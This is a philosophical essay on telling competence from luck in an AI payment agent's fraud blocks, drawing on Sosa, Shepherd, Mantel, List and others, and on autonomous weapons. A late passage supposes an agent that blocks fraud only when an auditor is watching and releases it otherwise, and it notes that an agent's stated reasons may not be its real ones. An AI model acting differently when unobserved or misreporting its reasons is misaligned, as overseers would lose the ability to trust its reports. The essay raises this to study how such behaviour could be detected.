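An agent can have a competence and use it, yet still get the right result by luck. In an example from Donald Davidson, retold in Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021), a climber intends to kill another person by letting go of a rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. He was able to let go of the rope, he meant to do it, and his intention caused the rope to fall. But he did not drop it intentionally, because his hand opened from fright.

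Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, meaning that the right intention causes the right result in the wrong way. With the climber, the chain goes wrong between the intention and the movement. It goes wrong after the movement in another of Davidson's examples, where a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise scares a herd of pigs, which trample the victim. The same is true of Sosa's archer, whose arrow needed a second gust to undo the effect of the first.

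The typing correction, case 4 of the blocked payments, involves another kind of luck. A clerk's innocent correction made the account numbers differ, and the payee happened to be a sham firm. Nothing went wrong between the agent's check and the block, or afterwards. The agent was lucky because the mismatch it used as evidence had nothing to do with the fraud.

A competence can be necessary for a success that is still lucky, so asking whether the agent would have succeeded without its intention or competence does not exclude these cases. In all three, it would have failed. Without the intention, the climber would not have been frightened. If the archer had released the arrow badly, the same two gusts would not have brought it to the target, as Sosa points out. If the payment agent had not compared the numbers, it would have released the payment.

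### Manifestation

Sosa answers that the success has to manifest the competence. He treats manifestation as a basic relation, which we can recognise in examples but cannot define in other terms. Suppose a ray that would shatter even an iron dumbbell breaks a fragile glass just before it would have smashed on the floor. The glass was fragile and it broke, but its breaking did not manifest its fragility.

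On this view, the rope's fall manifests the climber's fright, not his ability to let go, and the archer's hit does not manifest her skill. In the typing correction, the agent's decision to block manifests its skill at comparing numbers, but the correctness of that decision does not manifest this skill. These verdicts are plausible, and each concerns a single event, so we don't have to work out what would have happened on other occasions.

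The verdicts rest on intuition, which is a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a complaint that virtue epistemology is uninformative because we do not understand well enough what it is to believe something "because of" a virtue. The glass is also an easier case than the archer. The ray would have shattered even an iron dumbbell, so the glass's fragility made no difference to whether it broke, whereas the archer's skill did affect whether she hit the target. Someone could therefore agree about the glass and remain unsure about the archer.

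The same difficulty could arise between the bank and its supplier. Suppose the supplier says that the agent's real competence is in noticing irregular paperwork, that sham firms produce a lot of it, and that the block in the typing-correction case manifests this competence. If manifestation is basic, the bank can only reply that the case does not strike it that way. The obvious way to settle this is to check how often corrected digits and sham firms occur together, but that means looking at other payments.

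### Safety

Another way to tell competence from luck is to consider what would have happened in similar cases. A success is safe if the agent would not easily have failed. Shepherd reports how the philosopher Pavese applies this idea to beliefs. A belief is safe if it is true in all close cases, and weakly safe if it is true in most or sufficiently many of them.

An action can be safe even when the belief behind it is not. Shepherd imagines a high jumper who always sees the bar as higher than it is. This false belief makes her jump with more force, so she reliably clears the bar.

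As expected, both the archer's success and the agent's success in the typing correction case count as lucky under the safety condition. The archer would have missed if the second gust had been a little weaker. The agent would have found no difference and paid the sham firm if the clerk had typed the digit correctly.

The climber is a harder case because his success is safe even though he lost control of his hand. He already intended to let go, and if his nerves had held, he would probably have dropped the rope deliberately a moment later, so the other person falls in nearly every close case. If the climber's fright nearly always loosens his grip, the success is safe even when we compare only the cases in which he is frightened. A success can therefore be safe without coming from competence.

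According to *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021), Duncan Pritchard holds that knowledge requires both safety and ability, and he gives the two conditions equal weight because each answers to a fundamental intuition. If we extend this view to actions, the ability condition can exclude the climber. But adding a safety condition still leaves us to explain what it takes for a success to come from ability.

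### Fake barns

A success can also be apt without being safe. In a well-known thought experiment, Henry is in the country with his son and points out a barn. The barn is real, and he sees it in good light. But he doesn't know that the locals have replaced nearly every other barn in the area with a fake, and he would have taken any of the fakes for a barn.

Pritchard argues that Henry's belief is apt, because he reached the truth through his good eyesight, but that Henry obviously does not know that he is looking at a barn. If Pritchard is right, knowledge requires more than aptness, and a safety condition would supply the missing requirement.

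Sosa holds that a performance can be apt even if it might easily have failed. An archer's hit can be apt even if she only narrowly avoided being drugged before the competition, or if a rare combination of weather conditions held off a gust that would have ruined the shot. He thinks someone can likewise know something despite having come close to error.

Some philosophers defend the link between knowledge and aptness by accepting that Henry knows, others by denying that his belief is apt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people without philosophical training overwhelmingly described such cases as knowledge. These results count against Pritchard's claim that Henry's ignorance is obvious, though most people could be wrong about the case.

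Gómez Alonso, who defends Sosa, objects that requiring safety makes knowledge depend partly on unrealised possibilities instead of the believer's own powers. For example, if the locals put the real barns back, Henry's belief becomes safe, although his eyesight, the barn and his view of it have not changed. Gómez Alonso also argues that safety theories have no principled way to distinguish a safe environment from a mimic, which produces the effect of a disposition without the disposition. A clerk who secretly corrected all the payment agent's errors would make its results safe without making the agent competent.

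The payment agent could be in Henry's position. Suppose an update scrambles every entry in the account file except one, and the next order happens to be an honest payment to the supplier whose entry survived. The agent compares the numbers, finds that they match and correctly releases the payment. If the honest payment had been to any other supplier, the agent would have found a false mismatch and blocked it.

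The release looks apt, since the agent read a correct entry and drew the right conclusion, but it is clearly not safe. One could deny that it is apt by counting the whole file as part of the agent's situation, which would make that situation unsuitable for its competence. The bank can ask whether the success came from competence to decide whether the agent handled this order well, but it has to ask about safety to decide whether the agent should process the next one. It should stop the agent until someone repairs the file.

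### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd tries to explain what makes a causal chain non-deviant without treating manifestation as basic. If someone exercises control when their plan causes matching behaviour in a non-deviant way, then "non-deviant" can't just mean "controlled", or the account would be circular. To avoid this, Shepherd first explains what it is to have control, then uses that to explain what it is to exercise it.

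One of his examples is Frankie, a poor baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. We can find out how much control Frankie had by keeping his intention the same and changing the circumstances slightly. The ball might come in an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, or his muscles might be a little more tired. Frankie would seldom hit a home run under these changes, so he had little control over hitting one.

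In Shepherd's definition, an agent has control to degree *d* over a goal in a set of circumstances if and only if

- the agent achieves the goal in a proportion *d* of those circumstances,
- the set is well selected, and
- a plan that includes the goal helps to cause the agent's behaviour in every one of them.

A parallel definition measures how closely the behaviour matches a plan. Suppose Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. Of these, 11 hit it, 46 land within an inch of it and 82 land within five inches. His degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for getting within an inch and 0.82 for within five inches.

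A well-selected set of circumstances is large enough that adding more would hardly change the success rate. Whoever selects it also has to specify what stays fixed and what varies. An amateur may throw darts well in his own pub but badly elsewhere, so his degree of control depends on whether the set includes other pubs. Shepherd doesn't think any single set gives an agent's true degree of control. An agent might score 0.8 across one set and 0.26 across another, and averaging the two could hide the reason for the difference.

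In Shepherd's account, plans are mental states, such as intentions. But he notes that engineers and biologists use "control" in a similar way for systems that may not be agents, so we can treat the payment agent's instructions as its plan.

He then uses success across circumstances to define non-deviant causation. An agent's behaviour in a particular situation is non-deviantly caused if and only if

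- it matches the plan to a degree that is within the agent's normal range across the set,
- it came about by causal pathways that lead to this degree of match often enough across the set, and
- the plan is one of its causes.

An agent that meets these conditions exercises control to the degree that its behaviour matches the plan. The set of situations has to be "comprehensive", meaning that it starts from the actual situation and includes every relevant factor, with some estimate of how each could vary. Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. He does badly across situations selected for his anxiety and well across situations selected for his rest, so we have to include both facts to judge what he did on one occasion.

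An agent can succeed "often enough" and still fail most of the time. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time. If the same causal pathways lead to both the successes and the failures, he counts all of them as non-deviantly caused, although the successes also owe something to luck. A low success rate alone therefore does not show that a success came about in the wrong way.

### Testing Shepherd's account on the three cases

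In ordinary weather, a gust that blows an arrow off course is seldom followed by another that blows it back, so the archer's hit is deviant on Shepherd's account. But Shepherd thinks the archer hits the target intentionally if the correction is reliable, as when an archer shoots round a bend where the wind always pushes the arrow off course and a tree always nudges it back. Sosa denies this about a similar shot. Shepherd suspects that people share Sosa's intuition because they imagine a wind that could easily have blown differently.

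Miracchi's parallel example about knowledge supports Sosa's side. Fred always tells George the opposite of what happened on his trip, and George always tells Creola the opposite of what Fred told him. Creola reliably ends up with the truth, but Miracchi denies that she has knowledge.

Shepherd's verdict is more convincing for machines. Suppose the bank's scanner reverses the digits of every account number, and the program that reads the scans reverses them again. The agent's successes depend on two errors that cancel out, but nobody would call them lucky for that reason. Creola's case may seem different because either friend could decide to tell the truth one day, and the process would then be less reliable than described.

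The account has more trouble with the climber. If fright seldom makes climbers drop ropes, the account correctly classes his success as deviant. But suppose he plans only to make the rope fall, and his grip is so loose that any disturbance would make him drop it. Shepherd discusses a similar case, in which an angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviantly caused however it happens. By the same reasoning, the climber exercises control when fright opens his hand. That is hard to believe, because he doesn't control a hand that opens from fright, however reliably it opens.

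A condition proposed by John Bishop, which Shepherd also discusses, handles this case better. Bishop requires the behaviour to be sensitive to the intention, so that if the agent had intended something different, across a sufficiently wide range of alternatives, the behaviour would have differed to match. If the climber had intended to wait a minute before letting go, his fright would still have opened his hand when it did, so he did not exercise control.

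Sensitivity alone does not separate competence from luck either. Erasmus Mayr describes one man who can wiggle his ears in only one way, and another who lacks this ability but wiggles his ears once through a deviant causal chain. Neither man's ears would have moved without his intention, and neither man could have moved them differently by intending something else. Shepherd replies that repeated attempts would distinguish them, because only the man with the ability would keep succeeding. It therefore makes sense both to repeat the attempt in different circumstances and to change what the agent is trying to do.

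In the typing correction case, whether the correct block came from competence or luck depends on how we describe the causal pathway. If we describe it as a changed number leading to a block, it usually produces correct blocks. If we include the clerk's correction that changed the number, it seldom does. Suppose one payment in 200 is fraudulent, and corrected orders are no more likely to be fraudulent than others. Then only one in 200 blocks caused by a correction is right.

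This is the generality problem again, but here there is a good reason to prefer the narrower description. The correction is relevant because it changes what the new number indicates, and Shepherd's comprehensive set has to include relevant factors. Adding that the payee is a sham firm would make the success rate 100%, but we also have a reason to leave this fact out. It did not cause the agent to block the payment, so it is not part of the pathway. In the diverted payment, by contrast, the fraud was part of the pathway, because the thief entered his own account number, which led to the block.

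### Varying the case

These ideas suggest a procedure for testing whether an AI agent's successes come from a particular competence.

1. Name the competence, including the aim and the evidence that the agent is supposed to use.
2. Change something that should matter, and work out what the right result would now be.
3. Change something that should not matter, while keeping the right result the same.
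4. Check whether the agent still gets the right result after each change.

Harding and Sharadin use similar changes to find out whether a model is trying to do a task. Here the purpose is to find out why it succeeded.

In the diverted payment case, if the engineers replace the thief's account number with the supplier's, which makes the payment legitimate, the agent releases it. If they add or remove a grey border instead, the agent still blocks the fraud. Its decision depends on the account number rather than the border, as it should. The block in the grey border case fails at the third step.

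In the typing correction case, the agent passes the border test because it did compare the numbers. The engineers have to change the facts about the fraud to find the problem. If they make the numbers match but keep the sham firm, the agent releases a fraudulent payment. If they replace the sham firm with an honest one but keep the corrected digit, the agent blocks a legitimate payment. The procedure can therefore detect this kind of luck only if the engineers know what made the payment fraudulent.

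### Ninety-five frauds, then sixty

Suppose the engineers collect 100 fraudulent orders in which a thief has changed the account number. The agent blocks 95 of them. To test whether it relies on grey borders, the engineers toss a coin to decide whether each order will have a grey border, and change nothing else. The agent now blocks only 60 of the 100.

If only the borders changed, at least 35 of the original 95 successes depended on them. The number could be as high as 40 if the agent now blocks all five frauds it missed before but only 55 of the 95 it caught.

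It is tempting to conclude that the 60 remaining successes came from comparing account numbers. But the coin tosses leave a border on about half the orders, so an agent that relies on borders will still block some of them. Suppose the agent originally caught *k* frauds without needing the border, caught the other 95 − *k* only because they had one, and still misses the same five. If half of the orders that needed a border keep it, then

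*k* + (95 − *k*)/2 = 60, so *k* = 25.

On these assumptions, 70 of the original successes depended on the border, and 35 of those remained successes because the coin flip left the border in place. If the engineers had removed every border and the agent had still blocked 60 orders, *k* would be 60. So the drop from 95 to 60 is hard to interpret without knowing how the engineers scrambled the borders.

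In Shepherd's terms, the agent has control to degree 0.95 across the original orders and 0.60 across the scrambled ones. The higher figure may predict next week's results well if fraudulent orders keep arriving with borders. But to judge the agent's skill at comparing account numbers, the bank needs a set of orders in which borders vary independently of fraud. Otherwise it could mistake for skill a success that depends on a coincidental link between borders and fraud, which could end when someone replaces a scanner.

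The engineers also have to test legitimate orders, or they would miss an agent that blocks every payment. They can put the correct account number back into each order and check whether the agent now releases the payment.

### What the figures leave open about one payment

The fall from 95 to 60 shows that the agent's success across this set depended heavily on an irrelevant cue. It doesn't show which successes came from competence. An order that the agent blocked both times may have kept its border, or the agent may have relied on another irrelevant cue, such as the typeface.

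A block is not clearly due to luck even if the agent would have released the order without its grey border. Suppose the agent gives an order 6 points for a new account number and 3 for a grey border, and blocks any order with at least 8 points. An order with both features scores 9, so the agent blocks it. Without the border, the order would score 6 and the agent would release it. The block depended on the border, but the account number contributed twice as many points. Carter has argued that knowledge can be due partly to luck, as long as it is due more to virtue. If the same is true of aptness, this block might qualify as apt.

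Knowing what happened inside the agent when it processed the order would help, but identifying the mechanism is not enough to tell competence from luck. Wayne Wu explains control in human action by how an intention directs attention to a target and links the target to an appropriate response. Shepherd objects that attention can also go wrong, so Wu needs to explain when the link is appropriate. Likewise, a record showing that the payment agent compared the account numbers would not distinguish the diverted payment from the typing correction, because the agent compared them in both cases.

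The altered orders are evidence about the original successes only if the agent processed both in the same way and the engineers changed only the border. If their editing also blurred the account numbers, the agent may have missed frauds because it could not read the numbers. The engineers can check for this by erasing each border and redrawing it in the same place. If the agent still blocks about 95 orders, the editing did no harm. They should also rerun the original orders unchanged, since some AI systems give different answers to the same input.

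Neither check would reveal a backup method that the agent uses only when an order has no border. Suppose the agent blocks any order with a border and compares account numbers only for the rest. If the engineers removed all the borders, it might still block 95 frauds, even though it first caught many of them by their borders alone.

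## Whether an AI agent acted for a reason

Kant denied moral worth to the shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty brings in customers. One fault of the profit motive is that it is unreliable, since it may favour overcharging a tourist who will never come back. But suppose the shop is in a small town where news travels fast, so honesty is always profitable. The shopkeeper then charges a fair price every time, yet the act still seems to lack moral worth. A fair price is right because the customer owes no more than that, and this fact did not influence the shopkeeper.

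Philosophers disagree about what ought to move him instead. On one view, it must be the thought that charging a fair price is right. Julia Markovits holds that an act has moral worth if the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives a child the correct change because the money is hers would qualify, even if he never thinks about morality. A machine would not need a concept of duty to meet Markovits's standard.

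The profit-minded shopkeeper acts for a reason, since profit also counts in favour of charging the fair price, but not for the reason that makes charging it right. With an AI agent, too, we have to name the reason before asking whether the agent acted for it.

### A competence to do what reasons favour

Susanne Mantel extends Sosa's idea of aptness to acting for a normative reason. On her account, someone acts for a normative reason when their action accords with that reason because of their competence to act in accordance with normative reasons. For the payment agent, this amounts to three conditions.

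1. A fact favours the action. The agent's block of the customer who had changed banks fails here, because the facts taken together favoured releasing her payment.
2. The agent exercises a competence to do what such facts favour.
3. The action accords with the reason because of that competence.

The third condition excludes the man who left for his appointment because a stopped clock happened to show the right time. He acted on the consideration that it was five, and that fact did favour leaving. But his competence at telling the time does not explain why he left when he had reason to.

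Mantel also distinguishes acting for a normative reason from succeeding at what one intends. Like Sosa's murderer, an archer who skilfully shoots a child in a playground does what he intends through competence. But there is no normative reason to shoot the child, so he does not act for one.

The competence has parts, which Mantel calls sub-competences. An agent has to represent the fact that favours the action, be moved by it, and carry the action out, and it can fail at any of the three.

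| Sub-competence | What the payment agent should do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the reason | register that a stranger's account has replaced the supplier's | it takes a clerk's innocent correction for a diversion |
| Being moved by it | decide to block the payment for that reason | it registers the new number but decides by the grey border |
| Carrying out the action | send a command that blocks this payment | it enters the wrong reference, and a second error sends the command to the right payment |

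Examining the parts separately helps with Gettier cases such as the typing correction. In that case the first part supplied a false premise and luck made up for it, although competence can seem to explain the success.

Mantel therefore applies her demand to the sub-competences as well as to the whole competence. She doesn't require each sub-competence to produce a true result, because some good reasoning starts from a falsehood. Suppose a thief's account number ends in 417 and the agent misreads it as 471. Neither number belongs to the supplier, so the misreading is close enough to the truth for the rest of the agent's competence to work as it should. The agent can still have blocked the payment for the reason that the account was a stranger's.

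The competence must also respond to reasons because of their normative character, and not merely to facts that happen to be reasons. One way to test a machine for this is to see what it does when a fact stops being a reason. If the payment agent still blocks a new account number after the customer has confirmed that she moved her savings, it is responding only to the number being new. An agent that releases the payment once she confirms is at least sensitive to what makes a new number matter.

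Errol Lord's view is similar but relies on know-how. He holds that to act for a normative reason is to manifest knowledge of how to use a fact as the reason it is. Suppose an experienced clerk and a trainee both hold a payment because the supplier's account number has changed, but the trainee does so because he believes changed account numbers are unlucky. The clerk knows how to use the fact, because she would ring the supplier, accept a proper confirmation, and look harder if the amount were also unusual. The trainee would do none of this, so he did not respond to the fact as the reason it was, even though it led him to hold the payment.

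Mantel could agree about the trainee, since someone so superstitious hardly has a competence to do what reasons favour. But the two accounts may differ about machines, because Lord's condition requires know-how and Mantel's requires a suitable set of dispositions. If know-how is just an ability, as some philosophers think, the two conditions differ little. If it requires understanding, a machine could meet Mantel's condition without meeting Lord's.

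### Other circumstances or the actual explanation

Both accounts are meant to exclude accidents, but philosophers disagree about what makes the connection between a reason and an action non-accidental. The dominant answer, which Heering (2020) calls modalism in *Actual Control*, is that the reason and the action must go together across a range of possible circumstances. For example, the agent would have released the diverted payment if the thief had left the supplier's number in place. Heering defends a rival view, explanationism, on which an action is a response to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, even if the two would not have gone together in other circumstances.

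Suppose the bank installs a second program that watches the payment agent. If the agent were about to release a certain payment, the program would change its decision to a block. The agent finds the thief's account number and blocks the payment itself. With the program in place, it would have blocked this payment whatever the number was. But it still seems to have responded to the thief's number, since the program did not intervene.

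A modalist can reply that we should consider only circumstances in which the agent decides by the same mechanism, without interference. This restriction gives the right answer here, but it requires a rule for when two decisions come from the same mechanism, which is the generality problem again.

Heering proposes that two facts are non-accidentally connected if and only if there is a unified explanation of why both obtain, meaning one that does not split into a separate explanation of each. In the diverted payment case, the thief's substitution explains both why there was a reason to block the payment and why the agent blocked it. In the grey border case, the explanation splits, because a forger accounts for the reason to block and a scanner accounts for the agent's blocking. It also splits in the typing correction case, where a sham firm accounts for the reason and a clerk's mistake accounts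 for the block.

These verdicts agree with Sosa's and do not require anyone to count similar payments. But a unified explanation is not always enough. Suppose a gang forges payment orders on an old machine that leaves grey borders. The gang's work explains both the reason to block the payment and the border that made the agent block it. But the agent never detected the forgery, so it is doubtful that it blocked the payment for the reason that the signature was forged. Heering can exclude this case because he requires the reason to give a *rational* explanation of the action. His account therefore applies to AI agents only if a machine's actions can have rational explanations.

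### What explains a machine's behaviour

Sandis (2021) argues in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* that a reason *why* a robot acts is not automatically a reason *for which* it acts. The reasons why it acts include how people programmed it, which he calls the structuring cause, and what it encountered in its environment, which he calls the triggering cause.

This is the difference between explanatory and motivating reasons. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture, but he acts on it only when he sees a doctor about it. Similarly, the engineers might find out why the payment agent blocked the payment by tracing the decision through its training data, its weights and the order it read. On Sandis's usage, they would not yet know whether the agent took anything to count in favour of blocking it.

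Whether an agent has to "take" a fact to favour an action, and what that involves, matters most where the action is a killing.

### Weapons and the right reasons

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove, and they offered two. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first as follows.

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, that is, if an exhaustive list of principles can capture it.
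2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. The first premise is weaker. *Should we stop killer robots* objects that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. Large language models have since made this objection stronger, because no programmer listed the principles by which they answer moral questions.

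One could still count a trained model as a code, since it consists of a finite set of numbers and instructions. That would keep the first premise true but make the second much harder to believe. McDowell's point was about rules that people could formulate and apply mechanically, so it gives little reason to think that no computation of any size could reproduce a good person's judgments.

The second objection, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue it, is that a weapon would not choose its targets for moral reasons, even if it always chose the targets that a good soldier would choose. This objection does not depend on codes.

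1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot have those states.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting an autonomous weapon make such decisions.

The argument has two versions because philosophers disagree about the mental states in the second premise. In one version they are a belief and a desire, such as the belief that a man is about to fire on civilians and the desire to protect them. In the other, the agent has to take a fact as counting in favour of the action, an attitude Scanlon describes as belief-like. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that a machine of this type has neither.

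They support the first premise with the example of two soldiers who kill only legitimate targets. One kills out of racial hatred, and the other is a sociopath whom moral considerations do not move. Most people would be uneasy about an army with a policy of recruiting such soldiers. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has neither hatred nor concern for anyone.

The unease is reasonable, but it may come from doubts about how the soldiers will behave rather than from their reasons. The racist is likely to kill prisoners once nobody is watching, and we may struggle to imagine a sociopath who could be trusted to follow the rules. To isolate the effect of reasons, we have to stipulate that both men will always behave exactly like a conscientious soldier. Some of the unease then goes away, though perhaps not all.

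Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the objection as a reason against using the weapons that other reasons can outweigh. *Should we stop killer robots* describes a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes. A machine without moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Using the soldier instead of the machine would mean 15 more wrongful attacks for every 100 targets. It is hard to see how the quality of his reasons could justify that, particularly to the people he attacks by mistake.

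The objection also has an odd consequence for landmines, which its defenders accept. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, while a more advanced mine might distinguish civilians from soldiers and spare them. Only the advanced mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons, so the objection applies only to the mine that kills fewer innocent people. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that the advanced mine's ability to spare civilians also counts in its favor and may outweigh the objection.

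*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) grants that autonomous weapons do not act for the right reasons but argues that they may still be preferable to human soldiers. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but they sometimes act for the wrong ones, which the weapons cannot do. On this argument, reasons alone would favour soldiers only if the soldiers were ideal.

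Whether autonomous weapons do better than soldiers here depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason compared with killing for no reason. Suppose that out of every 100 killings, regular troops commit 90 for the right reasons and 10 for wrong ones, while the weapons commit all 100 for no reason. If a killing scores 1 when done for the right reasons, 0 when done for no reason and −*w* when done for a wrong reason, the troops score 90 − 10*w* and the weapons score 0. The weapons score higher only if *w* is greater than 9. Someone who thinks hatred in war is that bad can accept the argument, but the fact that soldiers fall short of the ideal is not enough to establish it.

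### Acting for moral reasons without consciousness

A more direct reply is to deny that machines lack the necessary mental states. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that something could act for moral reasons without being phenomenally conscious, that is, without having subjective experiences.

Semler begins by arguing that beliefs and desires need not involve feelings. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but holding it does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and her desire need not involve any feeling either. Semler accepts that many human desires do involve feelings, but if some do not, then a lack of feeling does not by itself prevent a machine from having a desire.

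Acting for *moral* reasons requires more. Semler divides it into three abilities. For example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower route that would injure nobody. First, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant. Second, he has to treat it as a consideration against the quick route. Third, this consideration has to guide his decision, so that he would decide differently if the moral reasons were different. A conscious person may feel moved by the injury, but Semler argues that all three abilities could exist without that feeling.

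The philosopher Carissa Véliz disagrees, holding that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it has not felt every kind. Semler answers that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. But those people have all felt some pain themselves, so the example does not rule out Véliz's more modest requirement. Semler acknowledges this gap and also accepts that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. Semler concludes only that those who require consciousness now have to explain what it contributes.

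Purves, Jenkins and Strawser assume that a sociopathic soldier cannot appreciate moral reasons. Semler notes that psychopaths may instead understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but lack the motivation to act on them or choose not to. They would then be bad moral agents, and the soldier example would not show that an agent without feelings for others cannot act for moral reasons.

Mantel's account creates a separate difficulty for the version of the argument about taking a fact as a reason. She requires an agent to represent the fact that favours its action, but the representation may be purely descriptive, or even a perception. A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road need not judge that the child's presence counts in favour of braking. If the driver does not need this judgment, it is unclear why a machine should.

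A critic can still ask what it is for a machine to be *moved* by what it represents. On Mantel's account, the agent needs a disposition to have the appropriate motivation. If motivation always involves desire, the belief-desire version of the argument applies again, and answering it depends on Semler's reply. Together, the replies make it doubtful that a machine could never act for a reason, but they do not show that any existing weapon or language model does so. Semler explicitly excludes simple chatbots.

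### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a narrower claim about language models and systems that work the same way. Such a model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then selects one. The procedure may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random from several probable ones. With random draws, an agent built on such a model might block a payment on one run and release the same payment on the next.

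Keshet thinks this variability should not be seen as choice, because a random draw makes an output unpredictable without making the model its author. More broadly, Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet holds that a language model's outputs are like thermometer readings in this respect, and are guided by statistical patterns rather than reasons.

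The point about randomness is correct, but it does little to show whether the agent acted for a reason. If the engineers set the payment agent to take the most probable token every time, it would no longer pick tokens at random, and nobody would think that this change alone had given the agent the ability to choose or taken it away. Keshet's conclusion has to rest on the claim that a statistical process rules out acting for reasons.

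List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives reasons to doubt that claim. One can accurately describe a woman as a collection of neurons, none of which has a reason for anything, and it can still be true that she raised her arm because she wanted to vote. List argues that one can likewise describe an AI system in terms of its algorithm or in terms of its goals and representations. If the second description explains the system's behaviour better, this is evidence that the goals and representations are real.

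Keshet's answer to arguments of this type is that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it without making the beliefs meaningful to the system. List agrees that usefulness does not define having beliefs, but still regards it as evidence for them, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence for gravity. This seems right about beliefs that guide behaviour, but it is harder to establish from an explanation's success whether anything is meaningful to the system.

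Keshet also argues that developers train a model to predict the next token in human text, an objective that contains nothing about truth or meaning. But List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs might help a model predict well, so a model could acquire them as a by-product of training. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. Keshet's description is also incomplete for many current models, because developers then train them by reinforcement learning on outputs the models generated themselves.

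Keshet's conditions are for moral responsibility, and acting for a reason may require less. A three-year-old who moves her hand away from a wasp because it might sting her acts for a good reason, though she may not yet be able to endorse the action as a commitment or answer for it later. So even if Keshet is right that language models cannot bear responsibility, it does not follow that they never act for reasons.

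### Which goal made the difference

List also gives a test that engineers could try to apply. It concerns whether a mental state, such as an intention, is the cause that made the difference to an action. Two statements have to be true:

- if the agent had not had the state, it would not have performed the action, and
- if it had the state in other similar circumstances, it would perform the action there too.

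List's intention to vote "yes" passes this test when he raises his arm in a committee meeting. His arm would have stayed down without the intention, and he would still have raised it with the intention if the meeting had been slightly different. The exact state of his neurons explains the action less well, because a slightly different state could have realised the same intention.

We can use the idea to distinguish the AI counterpart of Kant's shopkeeper from an agent that acts for the reason the bank cares about. Suppose the payment agent can only block or release a payment. It may have the goal of stopping fraud or of satisfying an auditor who sometimes reviews its work. Suppose also that blocking takes more effort, so an agent with only the second goal releases every payment it believes the auditor will not see.

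| Payment | Auditor watching | Goal of stopping fraud | Goal of satisfying the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | yes | block | block |
| Fraudulent | no | block | release |
| Honest | yes | release | release |
| Honest | no | release | release |

Only the case in the second row separates the two goals. A bank that audits every payment would never see that case, just as the residents of the small town never see their shopkeeper deal with a tourist. If the agent blocks a fraud when it knows that nobody is watching, the wish to satisfy the auditor cannot have made the difference.

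The test has limits even in this simple case. An agent may have both goals, and either might be enough to make it block a watched fraud. List's first statement is then false of each goal separately, although at least one of them presumably caused the block. The second program that watches the payment agent causes the same problem, because it would have ensured a block whatever the agent's goal was. In such cases the engineers need to know what happened inside the agent on this occasion. Asking the agent why it blocked the payment may not help, since its stated reason may not be the real one.

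Even a clear result shows only which goal the agent acted on. The agent acted for a normative reason in Mantel's sense only if it also recognised a real fraud through competence, and an agent with a good goal could still have been looking at the grey border instead.

### Building reasons into a system

Engineers can write an agent's reasons into the system and make its decisions depend on them, instead of inferring the reasons from its behaviour. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) does this with a logic that John Horty developed. The logic represents normative reasoning as a "default theory", ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩, where *W* is a set of facts, *D* is a set of default rules, and < ranks some rules above others. A default rule *X* → *Y* means that *X* supports *Y* without guaranteeing it.

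Suppose *W* contains two facts, that the account number is new and that the customer has confirmed the change in person. *D* contains two rules:

- δ₁: the account number is new → block the payment
- δ₂: the customer has confirmed the change → release the payment

A rule is triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules the agent has already adopted, entail its premise. Here the facts trigger both rules, but the agent cannot both block and release the payment. If δ₁ < δ₂, the second rule has priority and defeats the first. The only stable set of rules for the agent to adopt, which Horty calls a proper scenario, then contains δ₂ alone, so the agent ought to release the payment. Without a ranking, each rule alone would form a proper scenario, and the logic would not determine which one the agent should adopt.

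The new number still triggers its rule even when the customer's confirmation outweighs it. This fits the ordinary idea that an outweighed reason remains a reason. It also lets a reviewer see which considerations were available to the system and why one prevailed. But someone has to supply the rules and the ranking, and in a hard case the ranking contains most of the moral judgment.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a system to acquire these rules gradually. They object to designs that combine an agent's goals and its moral constraints in a single opaque policy, which they call the flattening problem. Their architecture, GRACE, instead uses three modules. A moral module reasons with explicit rules to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can contain almost any AI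 agent, looks for the most effective way to act within those limits. A guard checks each proposed action and allows only those that comply.

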